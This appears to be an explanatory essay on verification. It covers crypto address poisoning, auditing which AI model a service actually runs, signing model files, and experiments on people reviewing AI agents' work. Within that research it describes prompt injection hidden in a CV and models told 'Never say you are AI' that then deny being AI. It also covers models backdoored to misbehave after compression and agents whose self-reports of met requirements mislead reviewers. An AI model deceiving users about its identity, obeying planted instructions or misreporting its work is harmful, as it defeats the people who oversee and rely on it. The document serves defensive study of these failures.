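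Address poisoning exploits the habit of checking only the first and last few characters of a cryptocurrency address. Suppose Ana regularly pays Ben. Transactions are public, so an attacker can see Ben's address and generate keys until one has an address with the same first four and last four characters. A modern graphics card can easily match eight hexadecimal characters. The attacker then sends Ana a tiny payment from the lookalike address, or creates a fake transfer of zero coins that seems to go from Ana to that address. Either transfer puts the lookalike address in Ana's transaction history, and she may copy it the next time she wants to pay Ben.

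In *Blockchain Address Poisoning* (2025), Taro Tsuchiya and colleagues found 270 million poisoning attempts against 17 million addresses on Ethereum and a similar network over the two years to mid-2024. Only 6,633 succeeded, roughly one in 40,000, but those cost the victims at least $83.8 million. Sending a poisoned transfer is so cheap that attackers can profit even if almost everyone ignores it.

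In December 2025 one user lost almost $50 million this way. The victim had first sent $50 to the correct address as a test, which is standard advice. The attacker responded by planting a lookalike address in the victim's transaction history, and the victim copied it for the full payment. The test had confirmed only that the first address worked, so it didn't protect a payment to a different one.

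In February 2025, hackers stole roughly $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. Bybit used a service called Safe to keep the money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer. The attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the web page that Bybit's signers used. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction it sent to the signers' devices gave the attackers control of the wallet.

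Each signer had a separate hardware device to approve transactions, which is meant to protect against this kind of compromised web page. But the devices showed technical data that a person couldn't readily understand. The signers approved it based on what they had seen in the browser, a practice known in the industry as blind signing.

A signer who carefully read the web page and the device would have seen a normal transfer on the page and nearly unreadable data on the device, so carelessness doesn't fully explain why the signers missed the fraud. A signer could have caught it by decoding the transaction on a separate computer, and a determined one might have. Requiring several signatures added little protection because all the signers were looking at the same falsified page.

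### Is skipping the check rational?

In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, defended users who ignore security advice. Following the advice takes effort every day, while the attacks it prevents are rare and often do the victim little harm. Herley argued that these users are usually making a sound economic decision, even if they never do the calculation.

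If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours cleaning up, the average loss is six minutes per user per year, or about one second a day. A precaution that takes each user more than a second a day therefore wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. Herley applied similar reasoning to checking web addresses for signs of phishing, where banks usually refund the stolen money, and to certificate warnings, which he thought were almost always false alarms.

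The browser data fit this fairly well. People mostly heeded malware and phishing warnings, which were nearly always right, and more often clicked through certificate warnings, which were often wrong. Messaging also fits, at least for people with no particular enemies, since the check takes time and most people who skip it will never regret it. Pairs of participants in Vaziripour's study took 11 minutes to find and complete the check, and as of 2021 no attacker was publicly known to have taken over the key server of a widely used messaging app.

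The same calculation gives a very different answer for large payments. Suppose reading a full cryptocurrency address takes a minute, which Ana values at 25 cents. The check is worth her time if its chance of catching a wrong address is more than 1 in 80 for a $20 payment, or 1 in 200 million for a $50 million payment. People who get used to skipping the check on small payments may also skip it on large ones, which would be a mistake even by Herley's standard.

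Herley's argument is also about the burden on the person who does the checking. A journalist who doesn't compare safety numbers with a source saves a few minutes, but the source may go to prison. An employee who approves company transfers all day bears the tedium of checking, while the company and its customers bear most of any loss. In these cases, skipping the check can make sense for the overseer and still be a terrible decision overall, so an organisation can't rely on self-interest to make overseers careful enough.

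Herley's user declines a check because it isn't worth the effort, but many users in the messaging studies tried to check and failed. Thirteen of Schröder's 28 students wrongly thought they had done the check, and most of Vaziripour's first 12 pairs put real effort into calls and personal questions that couldn't detect an interception. Bybit's signers had a similar problem, since they probably would have learned nothing by looking at their devices for a few more minutes.

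## Finding out which AI model is answering or was downloaded

People have no string of digits to compare when they wonder whether they are chatting with a machine or which model a service runs. The easiest check is to ask, but the answer then comes from the party whose identity is in doubt.

### Asking the machine

*RealityTest* surveyed 503 people in the UK, and 63% recalled being unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. It then showed 784 people from 49 countries the end of a conversation, such as a chat with a bank or a dating match, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

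Only 31% of the 3,152 replies asked the question directly. Another 18% asked about the speaker's life ("Are you married?"), 11% set a task such as joining a video call, and 3% tried known tricks for confusing language models. The remaining 37% didn't probe at all, partly because some participants ignored the instructions. People asked directly less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real match. The participants were told to find out, so the share who ask directly in ordinary life may be even lower.

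The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's service agent. The text models disclosed they were AI in 8% to 92% of replies, and the speech models in 10% to 57%. Models from one company could differ widely. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its GPT-5.1 86%. Evasive replies counted as failures, so a low rate doesn't mean a model usually claimed to be human. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model (26% against 18% for the text models), so someone who gets a vague answer may do better to ask again in different words.

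Whoever deploys a model can also tell it what to answer through the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before the conversation starts. The six models with the best disclosure rates admitted to being AI 75% to 91% of the time when they had no role to play. When the researchers added the sentence "Never say you are AI", the rates fell to between 3% and 27%. Scammers can add that sentence too, so asking a model whether it is an AI is least reliable where people most need an honest answer. A user can probably believe a model that says "Yes, I'm an AI", but a denial is very weak evidence that the user is talking to a human.

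Asking a model for its name and version works even less well. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked four openly available models who they were, 500 times each. The models could give their family name and developer, but when asked about their size or whether they were compressed, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time and often refused or made up a number. A reseller who wants to save money is likely to serve a smaller or compressed version of the same model, which would still give the right name.

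The name a model gives can also be wrong when nobody is cheating, so a customer who treats a wrong name as proof of fraud may accuse an honest service. In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) found that a DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations. With a suitable system prompt, every substitute Tian tested gave the name of the model the customer had ordered.

### Comparing many answers

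Auditors therefore ignore what a model says about itself and, as in Bruckner's method, compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. They start from the null hypothesis that the served model and the named model have the same output distribution:

P_served(y | x) = P_named(y | x) for every test prompt x and every possible answer y

The auditor rejects the hypothesis if the two samples of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

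Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the difference with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity of two answers from the named model) + (average similarity of two answers from the service) − 2 × (average similarity of one answer from each)

The main version measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both samples come from the same distribution, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them is zero on average.

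Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour and an animal." The named model answers "red fox", "red fox" and "red dog", and the service answers "blue fox", "blue cat" and "blue cat". The three pairs of answers from the named model share 2, 1 and 1 words, an average of 4/3. The service's three pairs also average 4/3. Of the nine pairs that take one answer from each, only two share a word ("fox"), so their average is 2/9. The MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/9, or about 2.2.

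To see whether 2.2 is unusually high, the auditor pools the six answers, splits them into two groups of three in every possible way, and recalculates the value for each split. Only one of the ten splits gives a value that high, so the p-value is 0.1. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the service never returned "red", because three answers from each side are too few to produce a lower p-value.

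Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. With the false rejection rate set at 5%, the median detection rate was 77.4% for copies they had compressed or watermarked (altered so the text carries a hidden statistical mark). The test detected all complete swaps except some between closely related Llama models, where it caught about three in four.

They then audited 31 endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) that nine companies used to offer Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. The test flagged 11, and each audit cost less than a dollar. The outputs of one company's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's original about as much as the outputs of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the outputs. Compression, a wrongly implemented setting or a watermark can also change the distribution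 of outputs, so a flag doesn't prove that a company cheated.

### Compressed copies and mixed traffic

Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer bits, so it takes fewer computing resources to run. The compressed copy gives nearly the same answers as the original, so the MMD is close to zero and hard to distinguish from random variation between samples. When Cai and colleagues tested 8-bit copies of smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, the same rate a test would get by flagging 5% of services at random.

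That is much worse than the median of 77.4% in Gao's study. Gao's figure includes watermarked copies as well as compressed ones. Cai and colleagues also set their threshold by reshuffling the samples, as in the example above, which can make the test less sensitive. Neither difference clearly explains the whole gap, so an auditor shouldn't count on the higher figure for 8-bit copies.

Substitution is harder to detect when a service sends only a share *s* of requests to the substitute, because the average answer moves only that fraction of the way towards the substitute's. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to *s*² of its full value. If one request in five goes to the substitute, an MMD of 2.2 falls to about 0.09, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution. Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance at this share.

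Text classifiers, which learn to recognise each model's style, have the same weakness with compressed copies. Earlier work found them about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate with larger and smaller models from one series. Cai and colleagues trained several classifiers to distinguish compressed copies from originals, using 10,000 answers from each version of a model. The classifiers were around 50% accurate, no better than chance.

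Token probabilities give a much stronger signal. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token it produced, and these numbers can differ between an original and a compressed copy even when the text is identical. But the auditor needs a reference copy for comparison, which rules out closed models, and the service has to provide the numbers. In March 2025 Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock provided none. The numbers also vary slightly between honest services because of differences in chips and software. Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware attestation, where the chip certifies which software and model it is running, but providers would have to adopt it.

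### Long conversations and reasoning summaries

Tian showed that a model continuing a conversation begun by another model picks up the first model's style. This weakens these audits, which rely on a model's style staying the same across conversations. A classifier detected a DeepSeek model standing in for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 97% of the time when DeepSeek had written all the earlier replies, but only 72% of the time when Sonnet had written them. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, detection fell from 87% to 54%. To test whether style was the cause, Tian rewrote the earlier replies in a third model's style, and the substitute's answers shifted towards that model's style instead.

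Long conversations also cause false rejections. Tian compared the answers nine models gave deep into a conversation with their answers in fresh ones, and the MMD test rejected each genuine model in at least 55% of repetitions. Answers to requests for random numbers, which Bruckner's method relies on, also changed. Google's Gemma 3 27B chose 3 as its "random" digit 94% of the time in fresh conversations but switched to 7 in long ones, choosing it 77% of the time. Bruckner's error rates come from fresh conversations, so they may not hold in the middle of a long one.

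Tian's solution is to send the same conversation to the official model and rank the service's reply among the official replies by how closely each resembles the named model. With four official replies, an honest service is equally likely to land in any of five places. Because it would come last one time in five by chance, the test combines several turns. After four turns, the test caught 81% of substitutes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions, at a cost of about $0.45 for Sonnet. The auditor needs access to the official model, which many customers of unofficial resellers don't have.

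A provider that wants to prove its honesty can also have a trusted auditor hide a signature in the short reasoning summaries that some services show next to an answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) have the auditor give each model a secret list of words and train a small add-on that makes the model's summaries use them more often. The auditor later counts these words to check which model wrote a summary.

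At a false rejection rate of 1%, the method caught an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, but 87% for the hardest pair of models. The main tests used models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are small by commercial standards. Paraphrasing the summaries reduced detection to 79%. Even a perfect result would identify only the model that wrote the summary, and a different model could have written the answer. The provider also has to install the add-on, so the method doesn't help a customer who suspects an uncooperative reseller.

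### What unofficial resellers served

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer closed models in places where the official service is unavailable and don't disclose where they send requests. They first checked code published with papers from two major AI conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that called language models used at least one shadow API. They then searched for those APIs' addresses elsewhere and found 17 resellers and 187 papers that had used them, 116 of which were peer-reviewed. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the study came out.

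Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and used a fingerprinting program to find the known model with the closest replies.

| Model sold | Closest match at reseller A | Closest match at reseller E | Closest match at reseller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5-7B |
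| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| GPT-5-mini | Same* | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Same* | Same | Same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same* | Gemma 2 9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

(An asterisk means that the right model was the closest match, but the replies were unusually far from the official ones.)

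Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a different model from the one the customer had ordered. Four matched a small open model from another developer, which is consistent with a reseller cutting costs. The other seven matched a model from the same developer, sometimes a larger or newer one, which is harder to explain as cost-cutting.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the program on six endpoints they had set up themselves. It wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At the 3% rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so random error is unlikely to account for 11 flags. But the trial covered only three kinds of substitution, so the program may be less accurate on others.

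The largest drop in quality came from a model that passed the fingerprint test. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through Google's own service. The three resellers averaged about 37% with what they sold as the same model, and its fingerprint matched at all three. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. The resellers' scores were almost identical, which suggests a common cause, but test scores aren't enough to identify it.

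The model that resellers A and E sold as GPT-5 had a fingerprint matching GLM-4-9B, which has only nine billion parameters, yet it scored just 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small should do far worse, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the resellers sent different requests to different models.

For this reason, Zhang and colleagues count only a fingerprint match with a specific other model as evidence of substitution, and even that doesn't prove an intent to deceive. A lower score or a failed MMD test shows that an endpoint doesn't reproduce the official service, but not why, so the MedQA gap shows only a difference in behaviour.

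Either problem can invalidate research. In one test of prompts meant to extract harmful answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google but about 0.67 through the resellers, so a safety paper based on a reseller's version would understate the risk.

Customers have few other ways to judge which model they are getting. Higher prices didn't predict smaller drops in accuracy, although a sample of 24 endpoints could easily miss a modest effect. Some resellers in the wider market now put "model verification passed" badges on their pricing pages, but a customer who relies on a badge is still trusting the seller's own claim.

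### What a signature on a model file proves

When people download a model instead of using it through a service, they have its files, so exact checks are possible again. If a file's hash matches the one the publisher announced, the file is the same as the publisher's. As with safety numbers, the announced hash has to reach the downloader by a route an attacker doesn't control.

A digital signature ties a model's files to whoever holds the signing key. Under the Open Source Security Foundation's standard (OpenSSF, 2025), a single signature covers a manifest of the model's files and their hashes, so changing any file makes the check fail. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, a successful check shows that the signature belongs to a known, trusted identity and that nobody has altered the model since it was signed. It doesn't show that the model is safe or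 accurate.

The downloader also has to know who should have signed the model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a tool that checks a model's signature against the signer identity the user types in the command. Someone who copies that identity from an impostor's page will successfully verify the impostor's signature, just as Ana could verify messages with an attacker's key.

For years, people downloading AI models had almost no signatures or verified identities to check. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) examined 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, as they stood in August 2022. Only 132 (0.21%) contained signed changes. Of 6,243 organisations, 199 had proved to the site that they controlled their web domain, leaving many others that impostors could pose as. *Signing in Four Public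 Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so downloaders couldn't run the usual signature check themselves and had to rely on the site's own "verified" label.

Signing has become easier since then. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing and verifying models of any size or format. NVIDIA now signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. But signatures protect only downloaders who check them or whose software refuses unsigned files.

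The closest evidence on what downloaders check comes from Jiang and colleagues' interviews with 12 experienced Hugging Face users. Most took a model's popularity as a sign that they could trust it, and many preferred models from large technology companies. They tried a few models, compared the results and deployed the best one. The selection process that the researchers reconstructed from the interviews has no step for confirming where a model came from, and only three of the 12 users raised security or privacy risks.

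Trying out a model is a sensible way to judge its quality but a poor way to detect tampering, because an attacker can make a model that behaves normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. There were few interviews, and they took place before the new signing tools existed, so habits may have changed.

### When the signed original isn't the file people run

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized copy, because the original needs too much memory. The copy often comes from a third party, who can validly sign it. But Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the signature proves only who published the copy. Someone who had secretly altered the weights could also validly sign the result.

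To confirm a compressed copy is faithful, someone has to compress the signed original again and compare hashes. This works only if compressing the same model in the same way always produces the same file. Liu and Tsai compressed one model with the same settings on two computers with different types of processor, and got different files in three of the four formats they tried. The cause was a compiler option that merges a multiplication and an addition into one step, which slightly changes the rounding. So, unlike with key fingerprints, a hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

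A verifier could get around this by recreating the publisher's exact set-up, but publishers don't record it. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None included enough information to rebuild its file exactly, partly because the format has no field for the compiler and its settings. For 148 of them, the original weights and any other data needed for compression were at least available.

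The missing details were often small. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. They could reproduce one using only the published information. Once they added the compiler setting and a list of the precision at which the publisher had stored each part of the model, they reproduced seven of the eight exactly on one type of processor.

Liu and Tsai also tested whether a verifier could tolerate small differences. In one comparison, honest copies differed in about 0.2% of their weights, mostly by tiny amounts. Random tampering changed weights by larger amounts, and the verifier could detect it once it affected between 0.02% and 0.2% of them, depending on how much the verifier knew about the publisher's set-up. But none of the statistical checks detected a small, targeted change that altered the model's answer to a simple question.

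They therefore recommend making exact rebuilds possible. Turning off the compiler option made the files identical on both computers with no measurable loss of quality, but as of September 2026 the option was still on by default. Publishers would also sign a list of everything that went into the compressed file. Independent volunteers could then rebuild the file and post the results publicly, so ordinary users wouldn't have to do it themselves.

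Even an exact rebuild confirms only the compression step. Other researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare an original model that behaves normally until someone compresses it. If an honest publisher compressed that model, the copy would be harmful even though every rebuild matched it.

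## Experiments on people reviewing AI answers and agent actions

An error in an AI's work may be harder to see than a mismatch between two key fingerprints, which is visible on the screen to anyone who reads far enough. The error may be in a line of code that the supplied tests never run, or the agent may have scrolled past an option on a web page. Approving faulty work is careless only if the reviewer skipped the check, but the reviewer may instead have looked at the wrong thing, misread the evidence or lacked the knowledge to judge it. Researchers study these failures by planting errors in an AI system's work and recording what reviewers do.

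### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic ran the largest of these experiments and published it in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

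The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier that reviews commands in auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The bigger doubts are about what the number measures.

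The drop from 17% to 5% may reflect habituation, but the two figures describe different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic didn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see it. If the timing wasn't random, the late group may contain more people who click quickly, since they get through the most prompts. Habituation during the session can't explain most of the failures, because about five in six of the testers who saw the command early approved it. They may have picked up the habit of approving commands in their own work.

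The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Developers would probably take more care with their own code, as Schechter's bank customers did with their own accounts. But the testers may have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

Anthropic was also justifying a product change. It didn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was, and it didn't report a false rejection rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. These gaps weaken the comparison with the classifier more than the finding that testers approved most of the commands.

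The experiment covered only coding, and people can do much better on other tasks. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people from outside the software industry each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of those. They spent only about eight seconds on each prompt, but the prompts were in plain language and the session was too short for anyone to get very bored. Their answers depended heavily on the action. About 79% refused to let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, while only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome.

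Anthropic recorded whether each tester approved the command, but not whether they had read it. Anthropic described the testers as developers in a chart caption, so most of them probably could have recognised a clearly dangerous command. The most likely explanation for the approvals is therefore that the testers didn't read the command, though the approvals alone can't confirm this.

### Bugs that passed the tests

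In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent to help. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that measured their heart rate and breathing, while software logged their messages, edits and test runs.

In two of the six tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code failed the supplied tests, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, its code had a silent defect, which the supplied tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned everyone that these tests covered only basic functionality.

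One task, for example, was to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds. The agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The logs are more useful than this average because they record what happened with the other 43 defects.

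| What the participant did | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one with the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it correctly | 4 |

On a strict reading, only the six cases in the first row were careless. In 28 cases people looked at the wrong thing, and in five they misread the evidence. But someone who reruns the supplied example because it's quick is also making little effort, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. Counting every general check as careless would raise the share of unfixed defects attributed to carelessness from 14% to 67%. The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement. A second researcher who coded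 a sample of the participants' messages and test code agreed with the first 75% of the time.

Gaze, heart and breathing measurements didn't reliably distinguish good reviews from bad ones. Across all silent-defect tasks, participants moved their eyes less often when they fixed the defect than when they missed it. But this difference didn't appear between the two tasks of the 16 participants who fixed one defect and missed the other.

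Time was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent 62% of the time without typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they didn't. A system that rated reviewers by how much they type could therefore count careful reading as idleness.

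### Why people were confident when they were wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants after each task how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first three tasks, average confidence was nearly the same whether people left the defect in (4.12) or fixed it (4.30).

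Their confidence is understandable, because the code looked plausible, the tests passed, and most people had done some checking of their own. One participant ran the tests, saw them pass, and "assumed the solution was correct." A general check that passes whether or not the defect is there cannot detect it, but it can still make the reviewer feel more thorough. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research in which developers found unfamiliar agent-written code hard to review and sometimes relied on passing tests.

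After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants' confidence barely changed in the next three, and it was still not a reliable sign of whether they had fixed or missed a defect. An organisation will therefore learn little about whether its overseers are right by asking how confident they are.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

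### Not looking

Some people know when they aren't checking an AI's work. Before the main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several said they approved commands without examining them, or watched videos while an agent worked. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others realized only afterwards that they hadn't been checking, for example when a cited article turned out not to exist.

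A visible failure may bring attention back, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect could easily be smaller than it looks.

General warnings help less. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised, for example by hiding instructions in a job applicant's CV. When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, few people noticed anything odd, and most didn't notice the disclaimer. Alerts that interrupted the work helped more, but most people still missed the attacks.

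When people approve prompts without reading them, the obvious remedy is to ask less often and save prompts for actions that could do real damage. If they still don't read the prompts, adding more explanation won't help, and something other than their attention has to stop harmful actions.

### Looking at the wrong thing

An agent also influences where its overseer looks. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* with web pages that used manipulative tricks, such as a ticked box that shares the user's data or a claim that a product is about to sell out. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and eight while watching a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent's actions.

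People avoided more of the tricks when they supervised the agent. Avoidance rose for ten of the 16 types, stayed the same for four and fell for two. With pre-ticked boxes, for example, it rose from 33% to 80%. Avoidance rose partly because Operator stopped to ask for confirmation before sensitive steps. Participants also tended to abandon a task when the agent did something unexpected, which counted as avoiding the trick even if they hadn't spotted it.

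However, participants said they hadn't noticed a manipulative design in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent picked. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one said. The difference is modest and comes from a small sample, but the participants' accounts explain it well, because they were watching the agent while much of the manipulation was elsewhere on the page.

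Reviewing the agent's steps afterwards has a similar problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that records its steps in an action trace, with descriptions and screenshots.

In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed. Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, and many checked only the final answer.

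In the second study, the researchers tried three ways of summarising the trace and asked participants whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 391 s |
| Short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 390 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a flowchart of the plan doesn't show this. Each format had different questions, only two of them with wrong answers, so the percentages are rough. But the ranking fits what participants said about their reasoning.

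Reviewers need help choosing what to check, such as a list of the assumptions the agent made, the options it passed over and the requirements nobody has tested. Telling them to look harder doesn't solve this problem. Feedback may also help. In the Dissanayake experiment, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They made extra checks about as often in both halves (92% and 91% of the time), but more of the checks in the second half addressed the requirements. Practice may account for part of the gain.

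### Misreading the evidence

Reviewers sometimes have the right evidence but draw the wrong conclusion. In 35 cases in the Dissanayake experiment, participants' targeted checks produced evidence that could expose the silent defect. In five of those cases, the participants didn't recognise what the evidence meant.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study shows how an interface can encourage this. They built a new display that marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged answers using both the old and new displays.

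With the new display, people who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6.

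The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement wrongly recorded as met in the trace still got a tick. Participants could click through to the screenshot, but a tick suggests that someone has already checked the requirement. The confidence result is based on 11 wrong acceptances per display, so its exact size is uncertain.

A display could reduce misreading by putting the expected result next to the actual one, so that the reviewer doesn't have to work out what the evidence implies. The verdict should come from something other than the agent under review. A neater summary of the agent's own claims makes reviewing faster, but it gives the reviewer no new way to tell if they are false.

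### Lacking the knowledge to judge

Skill made a large difference in the Dissanayake experiment. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend was statistically significant. Frequent use of AI agents didn't predict success.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in code about what must be true when it runs. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Adding plain-language explanations did not help overall.

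Technical skill doesn't help people who aren't looking for the problem. In the experiment with compromised agents, Li and colleagues found that technical professionals were no better than other participants at noticing the attacks. They suggest that experts judged the quality of the agent's output and assumed the agent was honest. The programmers in the Dissanayake experiment, by contrast, knew they had to hand in working code, so they applied their expertise to the right problem.

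Approval prompts sometimes leave out information that the reviewer needs and doesn't already have. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file, so even a careful reviewer can't tell from the prompt whether it's safe.

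*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much missing information matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what happened earlier.

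The researchers compared several versions of the prompt, with 20 volunteers for each. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. So missing information explained many of the errors, but not all.

The fuller prompt also took longer, with a median of 39 seconds per decision instead of 16. The extra time is easily worth it for a dozen requests in an experiment, but a developer who faces a hundred prompts a day would spend more than an hour reading them, and many would probably stop reading. Giving reviewers more information can therefore make them careless again unless they also get fewer prompts. If the reviewer lacks expertise, someone who has it has to decide, or the agent has to produce something simpler to check.

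### Earlier experiments with pilots' instruments and X-rays

Psychologists found many of the same problems before AI agents existed. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing. People whose only job was to monitor the engines caught nearly all the failures, so the misses came from having other work to do. Developers who answer permission prompts in the middle of a project also have to divide their attention.

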